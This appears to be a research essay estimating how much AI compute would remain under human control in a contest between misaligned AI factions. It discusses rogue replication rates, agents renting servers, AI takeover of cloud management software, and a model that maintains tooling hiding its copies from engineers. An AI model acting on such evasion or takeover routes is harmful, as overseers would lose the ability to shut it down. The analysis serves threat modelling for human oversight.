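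In the short run, US chip exports could add far more to China's compute than Huawei could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same 8-bit rating as an H100, so the shipment would be more than twice the official stock at the end of 2025. But King notes that US licenses reportedly allow each customer only 75,000 of these chips, so exporting 3 million would take 40 customers. The Chinese government might not want the chips either, since it has told Alibaba and other top technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia, according to Quartz (2026).

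### Would China act as one holder?

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the Chinese government brings the country's leading AI companies into a single national effort. For now, the chips are divided among companies. Epoch AI notes that its "China" category means companies based there and does not imply government ownership.

However, the government has ways to direct the companies. Its instruction to stop buying Nvidia hardware went against the commercial interests of Chinese developers, who still use that hardware when they can get it. The state also steers data centers toward places with plentiful wind and solar power, including Zhangbei, through a program launched in 2021. Horinger, Ulanqab and DeepSeek's planned campus are all in Inner Mongolia, where one regional government could send people to the buildings or cut their electricity. Huawei could be another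 point of control because it supplies and maintains the software for about 60% of the official stock.

Blablová and Rahman, however, describe Chinese compute as spread too thinly among dozens of developers for many of them to train a leading model. The Strategist, published by an Australian policy institute, reports that competition between local governments has led to speculative building and left many data centers idle. Owners of smuggled chips have reasons to hide them from foreign investigators, and dealers have described orders of just 200 or 300 chips. Even if every owner cooperated, engineers would have to adapt a model's software to run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that this can take months.

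So the government could probably withhold all the chips much sooner than it could use them together. Officials could keep them from an AI faction just by closing sites or cutting their power. Lending them to a faction, or using them to run a model officials trusted, would require working software on many different clusters and help from the companies' engineers. Idle data centers might be the easiest to lend, since nobody's work would have to stop, but only if they contain useful AI chips.

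Even a partial block could be large enough to matter. If the government could direct half of the compute inside China, it would have had about 1 million H100e to offer at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI's estimated lead over Anthropic of 553,000 H100e at the time.

All of this assumes that people control the chips. China has several leading AI developers, and one of their models could become a faction. Alibaba, like Google, designs chips, builds data centers and trains its own models. If a misaligned Alibaba model took over the company's machines, they would no longer be human-held, even if officials in Beijing believed they were.

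A national effort would make China easier to bargain with, but it would also make it easier for an AI to take over all of China's chips. While the companies run separate systems, an AI that took over Alibaba's fleet would still have to break into ByteDance's and Huawei's. If the government pooled the chips and let one model help manage them, that model might need to take over only one system.

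## Government-backed computing in the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere

The Chinese government influences AI compute mostly by giving orders to the companies that own it. Other governments would have to do much the same, because they own very little of the world's AI compute themselves.

### Supercomputers that governments own

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, each of which had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when it opened. Public owners held about 60% of the total performance in 2019 but about 15% in early 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and systems with mixed ownership or funding made up the rest.

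The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. In 2019, the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025, the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

The true public share is probably well below 15%. The data set covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. If 15% were right for the whole installed stock at the end of 2025, public owners would have had 3 million H100e, nearly as much as all the unlisted owners held. But most of the unlisted owners' compute probably belongs to neoclouds.

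El Capitan was the largest public machine in the data set, with roughly 44,000 H100 equivalents. That was 22% of Colossus's compute in March 2025 and is about 4% of Colossus 2's now. El Capitan and the two systems planned at Argonne would together have less than a third of Colossus 2's compute. Companies hold every site on Epoch AI's current lists of the five largest by power and the five largest by compute.

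Government agencies can also rent chips from commercial clouds. This lets them use more compute than they own, but the cloud company's staff still control access to it.

### Capacity running and capacity announced

Governments have promised far more compute through national AI programs than these laboratories have. The largest project is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati AI company G42 leads a group of American partners. Five gigawatts is about a third of the combined power of the 96 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

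The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Its developers promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. In late November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no running compute there. It projected that the 200 megawatts would start in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site was a year old, so part of the cluster could already have been running.

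For other countries, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists the gigawatt-scale projects that companies and governments have announced. It doesn't give the capacity already running in Saudi Arabia, India or South Korea, or how much of the announced capacity their governments would own.

| Place | Running | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | none at Stargate UAE in late November 2026 | 5 GW |
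| Saudi Arabia | no figure | 3.5 GW in three projects; over 6 GW in a newer plan |
| India | no figure | 5 GW in three projects |
| South Korea | no figure | 4 GW in two projects |
| Europe, all owners | about 2 GW expected by the end of 2026 | almost 21 GW by 2031 |

The newer Saudi plan belongs to Humain, a company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion for 1 gigawatt. At that price, the Saudi plan's 6 gigawatts would cost about $227 billion, and the $2.5 billion would cover about 1% of it. Humain would still need to raise the rest, though it could borrow much of it or get it from the Saudi state.

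The European Union's own program is also small next to the region's total. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centers, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). If a euro is worth about $1.15 and the centers cost as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE, €30 billion would pay for roughly 0.9 gigawatts, or 1.8 million H100e. That is about 4% of the capacity that Europe 2031 projects for Europe by 2031, so governments would own little of the compute on European soil even if they controlled all seven gigafactories.

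### Regional shares through 2031

Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% today, or roughly 1 million H100e of the stock at the end of 2025. It forecasts that the share will rise to 8% in 2028 and fall to slightly above 5% in 2031, because other regions will be building faster by then. It also forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have about 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. It measures these shares in gigawatts and assigns them by data center location, so an American company's site in Norway counts as European.

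About nine tenths of the European capacity in the 2031 forecast doesn't exist yet. Europe 2031 added up known and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts and assumed that companies would build most of them. If companies built only half of the additional 19 gigawatts and the chips for the other half went to other regions, Europe's share in 2031 would be about 3%. The forecast could also be too low, since some developers haven't announced their plans and no complete public list of European sites exists.

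The 11% share for the rest of the world is even less well supported. It amounts to about 41 gigawatts of the forecast's 2031 world total of about 370. The gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 names, including several in Canada and Brazil, total almost 24 gigawatts. Even if all of them opened on time, another 17 gigawatts would have to come from existing data centers, smaller projects in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan, and unannounced sites. Europe 2031 concedes that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may be more likely to fail than those in the United States or Europe.

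American politics could also hold back these projects, since many depend on American companies. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centers in other countries. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff and gave no details. The tax may never be imposed, but a developer deciding whether to start a project abroad now has to allow for it.

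### Who controls Stargate UAE

Epoch AI thinks Stargate UAE's chips will belong to G42, a company with close ties to the Emirati state. A G42 company, Khazna Data Centres, is developing the site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

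OpenAI and Oracle, not G42, plan to operate the cluster jointly, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. Those agencies would presumably use OpenAI's models as customers and so could not choose what else the chips run.

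The US government controls the supply of chips. It authorized Nvidia exports to G42 in November 2025, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The US doesn't generally publish export licenses, so the exact conditions are hard to check. Epoch AI cites reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for American technology.

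The reported limit of 100,000 chips a year would constrain the site. Its first 200 megawatts would hold about 253,000 H100e, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which is a full year's supply under the limit. The full gigawatt would hold about 2 million H100e, or 800,000 GB300s, which would take eight years to buy. Newer chips will each do more work, so the site could fill up sooner, but Washington could keep it well below its planned size by not raising the limit.

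Suppose the cluster were running and OpenAI's model became an AI faction. Emirati officials could send people to the site and cut its power. Lending the chips to another faction would be much harder, because OpenAI and Oracle would run the software that grants access. Emirati engineers could take over the machines and install new software, but that might take weeks, and the US could stop supplying chips and support. American officials could order Oracle to revoke OpenAI's access, but they couldn't send police to the building.

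Iran has shown that a hostile government can disable data centers it has no legal claim to. In March 2026, its attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces later released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. According to a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, the UAE will probably spread the later phases of the campus across the country. Officials are also considering air defenses, underground buildings and backup power. G42 says work is going as planned.

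The same protections could make a misaligned AI harder to shut down, because officials would have to reach several sites, each with its own backup power.

### Taking over private chips in an emergency

A government that owns few chips could try to commandeer other people's. In the United States, the obvious law to use is the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 in response to the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes it as a broad set of presidential powers to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense. According to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, the original law allowed the president to requisition private property, but Congress has since let that part expire.

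The remaining powers could still give the government a lot of compute. The president can put government orders ahead of everyone else's, so a cloud company would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense, which seems broad enough to cover a data center. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and has barely used the power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

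A separate part of the act lets the government buy chips. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) proposes using this power to set up a public cloud and argues that the president could waive the usual requirement for Congress to approve purchases above $50 million. But the balance of the fund that would pay for the chips can't exceed $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriations. At the full Stargate UAE cluster's projected cost of about $19,000 per H100e, that would buy about 40,000 H100e, slightly less than El Capitan has.

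No president appears to have used the Defense Production Act to take control of privately owned AI chips. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order that has since been rescinded. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic to get its model on the Pentagon's terms, but he did not ask for its compute. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that Trump's two determinations under the act that April covered the electrical grid and large-scale energy infrastructure. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, suggests saving the allocation power for an emergency.

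The government's legal case would probably depend on what a company already sells. The regulations normally let a company refuse a priority order for a service it doesn't provide. Amazon already rents out AI chips, so it would have little basis for refusing to rent them to the government. A company that keeps its chips for its own products could argue that renting them out would be a new service. The government would then have to rely on its less tested power to allocate facilities.

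A company that objected would probably obey under protest, because the act carries criminal penalties, while asking a court to block the order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes do so within days, which might be fast enough to interrupt the government's plans in a contest lasting weeks.

The law might also have lapsed by the time the government needed it. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that the act would expire again in December 2026.

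While it is in force, the act could give the president access to far more compute than the government owns, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But an order to a cloud company works only if the company's staff still control the machines.

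## How much compute lies outside each AI faction's reach

An order, a contract or a manager's decision can move chips only while people control the machines. How much compute people could bring to a contest therefore depends on how far each AI faction's reach extends. Reach widens in four steps, and different people could stop the faction at each one:

- Chips that already run the faction's model. The developer's staff can stop the jobs, and a landlord can close the developer's account or cut the power.
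- Other chips of the same owner or landlord. Managers can refuse to reassign them, and customers who have paid for them would notice if they disappeared.
- Chips the faction could rent. Cloud companies can turn down the order, banks can block the payment and governments can forbid the deal.
- Chips whose management software the faction could take over. Security staff can lock it out if they notice in time. If they don't, someone may have to go to the building and disconnect the power or the network.

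A faction could also extend its reach by force, for instance if its human allies occupied a data center. Chip counts can't show how likely that is, so the estimates below leave out this possibility.

### What the leading developers were using

Epoch AI estimates how much compute exists and how much the leading developers use, but not how much lies outside an AI's reach. The fractions below are our own calculations from its figures for the end of 2025.

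OpenAI was probably the largest user, with 1.74 million H100e. That was 9% of the 20 million H100e sold by then, 11% of the 16 million running if installation takes one quarter, or 15% of the 12 million running if it takes two. So 85% to 91% of the stock was not in use by OpenAI.

The five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% to 51% of the stock, so roughly half to two thirds was outside their use. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total they used was probably between 5.2 and 7.5 million H100e. If 16 million H100e were running, that would leave 53% to 68% that the five developers were not using.

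These figures leave out the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs itself, on up to 435,000 H100e. Including them lowers the share of the stock that the OpenAI model does not currently use to between 82% and 89%.

### Other chips of the same owner or landlord

OpenAI's three main cloud providers own far more compute than OpenAI rents. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had about 3.5 million H100e, Oracle about 1 million and CoreWeave 0.85 million. Together they held 27% of the installed stock, three times what OpenAI was using.

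Anthropic used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, but its two main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, were larger than OpenAI's. Together they owned about 7.5 million H100e, or 37% of the stock. A Google model could reach 25% of the stock on Google's own machines, and a Meta model could reach 11% or 12% on Meta's.

Anthropic has less direct control over its 37% than Google has over its 25%, because two other companies would have to hand over machines that they use themselves or rent to others.

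New contracts have greatly increased the share of the world's AI compute owned by companies that rent it to OpenAI or Anthropic, although no chips changed owners. Adding Google and Amazon to OpenAI's providers raises their combined share from 27% to 64%, counting both added fleets at their 2025 size. Anthropic's providers reach 62% when Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX are added to Amazon and Google.

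The chips within reach of each faction are mostly the same ones. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, which now rent to both OpenAI and Anthropic, held 59% of the stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. In a contest between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, that compute would be within reach of both. People might still control it, though, and the four companies' staff could give more of it to either model or to neither.

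### A strict lower estimate

A pessimistic assumption is that every hyperscaler's fleet ends up with one AI faction or another. Google and Meta build leading models themselves, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent machines to companies that do. Epoch AI estimates that these five own 71% of the world's AI compute, which would leave 29%, or about 5.8 million H100e, outside the factions' reach.

Some of the remaining compute also serves AI developers. SpaceX develops its own model, Grok, so its 0.55 million H100e should be subtracted too. Neoclouds have promised much of their capacity to AI developers and hyperscalers, but nobody publishes the total. This calculation therefore reuses two assumptions from the estimate for small clouds, that neoclouds have committed 65% of their compute to these customers and that they own 60% of the unlisted compute outside China. These assumptions remove about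 0.55 million H100e at CoreWeave and another 0.6 to 1.1 million at other neoclouds.

That leaves 3.5 to 4.0 million H100e, or 18% to 20% of the installed stock. Between 40% and 70% of that compute is in China, depending on how many chips smugglers moved there.

It makes sense to count China's chips as outside both factions' reach if the contest is between two American models. Counting them as human-held compute makes less sense if one faction is a Chinese model, or if nobody can reach an agreement with Beijing. Excluding them leaves 1.3 to 2.1 million H100e, or 6% to 10% of the stock.

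The table collects these estimates. In the last column, the high end counts every chip sold and the low end assumes only 12 million H100e were running. The rows based on ownership assume each owner had the same share of its chips running.

| Compute counted as within reach | Share of the stock outside | Compute outside (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's present use | 85–91% | 10–18 million |
| OpenAI's present use and the copies Microsoft runs | 82–89% | 10–18 million |
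| OpenAI's and Anthropic's present use | 76–85% | 9–17 million |
| Present use of all five developers | 49–69% | 6–14 million |
| Fleets of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 73% | 9–15 million |
| The same fleets plus Google's and Amazon's | 36% | 4–7 million |
| All five hyperscalers' fleets | 29% | 3.5–5.8 million |
| Hyperscalers, SpaceX and committed neocloud capacity | 18–20% | 2.1–4.0 million |
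| The same, plus all compute in China | 6–10% | 0.8–2.1 million |

Better chip counts would narrow this range only a little. The OpenAI figure varies by six percentage points depending on the assumed installation time, and by about 80 depending on what counts as within reach.

The last row makes the harsh assumption that all of Meta's advertising chips and every Google Cloud customer's machines are within AI factions' reach, but its estimate could still be too high. If neoclouds had committed all their compute to AI developers and hyperscalers, the only remaining holders outside China would be businesses, research institutes and national projects. They had roughly 0.6 to 1.2 million H100e, or 3% to 6% of the stock.

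### Chips a faction could rent

A model that controlled its developer's budget could get a lot of compute through ordinary purchases. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent the year before. The increase of about $34 billion would rent 2.9 million H100e for a year at $1.34 an hour, the median price Epoch AI assumed for Meta's rentals, or 1.3 million at the $3 an hour that Anthropic was paying SpaceX. Even 1.3 million H100e would equal about three quarters of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

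Supply limits a faction more than money does. King's ceiling for Chinese rentals, about 9 million H100e, was an estimate of all the compute cloud companies could rent out after American developers had taken their share. Nearly all of that compute already has users, whom a faction would have to outbid. GPU rental prices had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

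Customers also have to wait between signing a contract and getting access to the chips. The wait can be only weeks when one owner has a whole site to give up, as with Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1. More often, the customer has to wait for the previous contract to end or for a new building to open.

A cloud company's sales staff could refuse a suspicious order, but this one would come from a well-known developer with a good reason to want more chips. The US government is also willing to license access to rented chips, as its November 2026 rule on Chinese customers shows, but that rule doesn't stop an American developer from renting more chips at home.

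### AI systems that acquire hardware on their own

A faction could also try to get chips without its developer's money or name. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) traces how AI companies' safety policies have treated autonomous replication. Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a model's release.

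This ability has since improved. Air and colleagues measured how often AI models could break into weakly defended test servers and start a working copy of an open-weight model there without human help. Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

Those servers were far easier targets than a commercial data center. The Opus models were also copying someone else's open-weight model, because they had no access to their own weights. A faction that spread this way would gain helpers but not more copies of itself.

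Other software agents can rent the compute. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a network of agents designed to rent virtual servers on a commercial market after a person has launched the first one. The test used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, so no real company had a chance to refuse to rent to the agents. The agents rented general-purpose servers, which are cheaper and easier to find than AI chips.

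A review of the wider evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it had opposite results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. Most of the successes in Air and colleagues' test came from later models than the review covered.

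In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. Companies could leave the exercise without any public notice, so the sample may favor those that were comfortable with the results.

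The agents in a rogue deployment of this kind would use their own developer's chips, so they wouldn't need to rent or steal servers. The deployment would be part of the faction's present compute use, but the developer's staff wouldn't know it was there.

### Could such agents get most of the chips?

Whether a small group of rogue agents stays small depends on how fast it gains members and how fast it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, put this into an equation:

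change in population per round = N × (κp − μ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and *p* is the chance that their joint attempt to get more compute succeeds. After a success, the group gains κ new agents for each existing one. Every round, the group loses a fraction μ to detection, expired access or empty budgets. The group grows when *p* is greater than μ ÷ κ.

If a group loses 10% of its members each round and each success adds one agent for every two members, the group must succeed 20% of the time (0.1 ÷ 0.5) to keep its size steady on average. At a 15% success rate it shrinks by an average of 2.5% a round, and at 30% it grows by 5%.

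If the agents work separately, their chance of success *p* is the same at any group size *N*, so a large group shrinks or grows at the same rate as a small one. If they share discoveries and divide the work, *p* can rise with *N*. A large group may then grow even though a small group of identical agents would die out, so safety tests on a handful of agents could miss the danger.

Crawley and Tanaka offer this as a toy theory, not a forecast, and two of its simplifications matter a great deal for AI chips. They hold κ constant, which assumes there are always more computers to take. They also hold μ constant, which assumes a million agents are no easier to find than a hundred.

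People arguing about rogue agents on an AI safety forum have disputed both points. One objected that a growing population of agents becomes easier to detect and shut down, and that its payments for compute are easier to block than its crimes. Another replied that GPU sellers often check identities very loosely, and that agents could recruit people to buy hardware or set up sham startups. One participant had recently rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check.

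Even the person who argued that rogue agents would be hard to eliminate didn't expect them to get 5% of the world's GPUs. That person thought the world could shut the agents out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. Five percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would have been 1 million H100 equivalents, less than OpenAI's fleet but close to Anthropic's.

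The scale of the task supports this view, since agents would need 125,000 servers of eight H100s each to get a million H100e. Three servers might go unnoticed, but 125,000 would fill several of the world's largest data centers. A few neoclouds would have to break promises to existing customers to supply that many, and they would probably want to know who was paying.

The argument is weaker for a faction backed by a large company. It also depends on agents getting chips one machine at a time, by buying, renting or stealing access. A faction that took over a cloud company's management software could get hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

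### Chips behind software that a faction could take over

Cloud operators use software to decide who may log in, which jobs run on which machines and when a customer's access ends. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run. Operators therefore can't assume that good conventional security will keep the strongest models out of this software.

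Something similar has already happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and to another company's servers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

How much compute a faction could gain from one break-in depends on how much software the owners share. The largest cloud companies mostly use their own software to allocate their machines, so a faction that took over Microsoft's systems would still have to break into Google's separately. Microsoft's fleet was about 17% of the installed stock at the end of 2025, and Google's was about 25%. Taking all five hyperscalers' fleets would require five successful break-ins, and the other companies would be on guard once one was discovered.

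Having to break into five companies separately is weaker protection than it sounds, because a model's chances at each company probably aren't independent. A model skilled enough to get into one well-defended company would have a better than even chance at the next. A model with a 50% chance at each company would get into all five only about 3% of the time if the chances were independent, but more often if success at one made success at the others more likely.

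Different companies' fleets also share suppliers. Nvidia provided a little over 13 million of the 20 million H100e, and its chips need Nvidia's driver software. A hidden flaw in that software could expose machines at dozens of companies at once. Large operators usually test updates on a few machines first, which might reveal the flaw unless it stayed inactive until later.

A faction would also have to choose between staying hidden and using many chips. If it could run unnoticed on 5% of Microsoft's fleet, it would gain about 175,000 H100e, a tenth of what OpenAI was using. If it took the whole fleet, Microsoft's customers would see their work stop within minutes, and staff could start cutting the power.

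Cutting the power would also leave Microsoft with no working chips to lend to the other side. Owners who wanted to keep their bargaining position would therefore need to stop an intruder before it reached the software that assigns the chips.

### When an AI already helps run the cloud company

It is easy to tell whether compute is still human-held at a university cluster that one engineer administers by hand, but much harder at a cloud company where AI models write the access software, read the logs and respond to alerts.

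Suppose managers at such a company order the removal of a suspect model from 10,000 servers. If engineers can do it with tools the model has never changed, the servers are human-held. If the model maintains those tools, it might mark the servers as clear while its copies keep running. Engineers could check by measuring the electricity going into the racks, since busy AI chips draw far more power than idle ones. But they would have to suspect something first, and their meters would have to be separate from the software the model maintains.

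The company could lose control of its fleet gradually. It might start by letting a model suggest changes that an engineer reads and approves. When there are too many changes to read, the engineer approves them in batches, and later the company may stop requiring approval for routine work. Managers keep the formal right to overrule the model throughout, but over time they lose the staff and knowledge to run the fleet without it.

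A fleet can also be human-held with respect to one faction but not another. If Claude maintained Amazon's access software, Amazon's engineers could still shut out an OpenAI model but might not be able to shut out Claude, even from machines that Anthropic has never rented. Claude's faction would then be able to reach Amazon's 2.5 million H100e, about an eighth of the installed stock, while OpenAI's would not.

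A cloud company could reduce this risk by having one developer's model write the software and a competitor's model check it. In a contest, each would have a reason to expose the other's tampering. The check would fail if the two models colluded, or if both had learned to overlook the same kind of flaw.

A practical test of whether humans hold a company's compute would be to switch off every AI model that helps administer it for a day and see whether staff can reassign a few thousand machines on their own. Google's advertising chips, which the strict estimate excludes entirely, would count as human-held if Google's staff could do this. A manufacturer's server room that the strict estimate includes would no longer count if the company had left its administration to a leading developer's model. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the world's compute would pass.

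## What share of compute could decide a contest

How much human-held compute matters in a contest between AI factions depends on how evenly matched the factions are. A small share can decide a close contest, but even a much larger share may make no difference if one faction is far ahead.

### If the larger side always wins

Let A be the compute of the larger AI faction, B that of the smaller one, and H the block that people hold. Under the simplest rule, the side with more compute wins, and people are pivotal only if:

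H > A − B

Suppose A has 28 units of compute, B has 20 and people have 12. A leads B by 8, so people can change the winner by siding with B. Any two of the three parties can beat the third. A and B together have 48 units against 12, A and people have 40 against 20, and B and people have 32 against 28. Each party needs one partner to win, so all three have equal power despite their unequal shares.

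Now suppose A has 31 units, B has 19 and people have 10. A can beat the other two combined, 31 to 29, so B and people have both lost all their power, even though people have lost only 2 units.

People are pivotal whenever A has less than half of the three-way total, unless people hold more than half and can win alone. The share they need rises with A's lead. If A has *r* times as much compute as B, people need more than (*r* − 1) / (2*r*) of the total.

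| A's compute relative to B's | Share of the total that people must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5% |
| 1.5 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 45% |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If their models had been the two factions, a little over 553,000 H100e in human hands would have been enough to decide the contest. Even the strictest estimate of the compute outside the factions' reach was larger than that.

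Under this rule, A wins if people stay out, so it doesn't need their chips and would offer them a deal only to keep them from helping B. B needs chips that can run its model. People's bargaining power therefore depends on a believable threat to lend their chips to B. Holders who could close their sites but couldn't quickly adapt them to another company's software would have little to offer either faction. The Chinese government may be in that position.

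The factions' needs reverse if winning takes more than a bare majority. If data centers are easier to defend than to capture, a side might need 1.5 times its rival's compute to win. A has 28 units and B has 20, so neither could win alone. Adding people's 12 units would give A a 2-to-1 advantage and victory, but would put B ahead by only 32 to 28, leaving a stalemate. A would therefore need people's chips, while B would pay people to stay out.

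### If strength only sets the odds

The smaller side sometimes wins real contests. Economists allow for this with a contest success function, which converts each side's effort into a chance of winning. The standard version, applied to compute, is:

A's chance = a^m ÷ (a^m + b^m)

Here *a* and *b* are each side's compute, including any chips that people lend. The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in a 1980 study of lobbying, and others have since applied it to lawsuits, patent races and wars.

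The exponent *m* measures how much an advantage in compute improves a side's odds. A side with twice its rival's compute has odds of 2 to 1 when *m* is 1, 4 to 1 when *m* is 2, and 16 to 1 when *m* is 4. At very high values of *m*, the side with more compute almost always wins. The table gives B's chance of winning in both examples.

| Compute of A, B and people | *m* | People join A | People stay out | People join B |
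|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 20, 12 | 1 | 33% | 42% | 53% |
| 28, 20, 12 | 2 | 20% | 34% | 57% |
| 28, 20, 12 | 4 | 6% | 21% | 63% |
| 31, 19, 10 | 1 | 32% | 38% | 48% |
| 31, 19, 10 | 2 | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| 31, 19, 10 | 4 | 4% | 12% | 43% |

With 31, 19 and 10 units, people had no power when the larger side always won. Here their choice of side changes B's chance of winning by 17 percentage points when *m* is 1 and by 39 when *m* is 4. They can't make B the favorite, but both factions would still have reason to bid for their chips.

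When *m* is 1, the size of the swing equals people's share of the total, so 1% of the compute is worth one percentage point however the rest is split between the factions. When *m* is 2, an extra chip helps a side most when it has about 58% of its rival's compute and a 25% chance of winning. A small human-held block would therefore help such an underdog more than a faction nearly level with its rival.

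Nobody knows what *m* would be in a contest between AIs. It would be low if the result depended on luck, such as which faction first found a flaw in widely used software. It would be higher if the contest consisted of many separate struggles, because good and bad luck would tend to cancel out.

The estimated odds also depend on the choice of formula. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which assumptions lead to the standard formula, based on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, and which lead to a common alternative, based on the difference. Suppose A has 28 units of compute, B has 20, and both formulas give A a 66% chance of winning. If both sides double their compute, A's chance stays at 66% under the ratio formula but rises to 79% under the difference formula.

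The main assumption in Skaperdas' derivation is that a party that stays out has no effect on the odds between the others. That would be wrong if either faction could seize idle chips during the contest, because the chips of people who tried to stay neutral would then be available to whichever faction reached them first.

### Does a share of compute secure a share of influence?

The parties to a contest might divide control instead of one side taking everything. People with 20% of the compute might then hope for about 20% of the influence over what happens next. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved two theorems about when a group can count on getting its share.

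Taylor's model is a "unit-sum game". Each of *n* players chooses an action, and the game divides a prize of 1 among them according to those actions and perhaps some unknown fact about the world. The rules treat all players alike. A coalition is a group of players who coordinate their actions. If each player stands for one chip, a coalition's share of the players is its share of the compute.

One theorem shows that a majority can sometimes take nearly everything. Suppose each player picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. A majority coalition can choose a number at random and have all its members pick it. Each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it, so the outsiders together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize, even if they make up 49% of the players.

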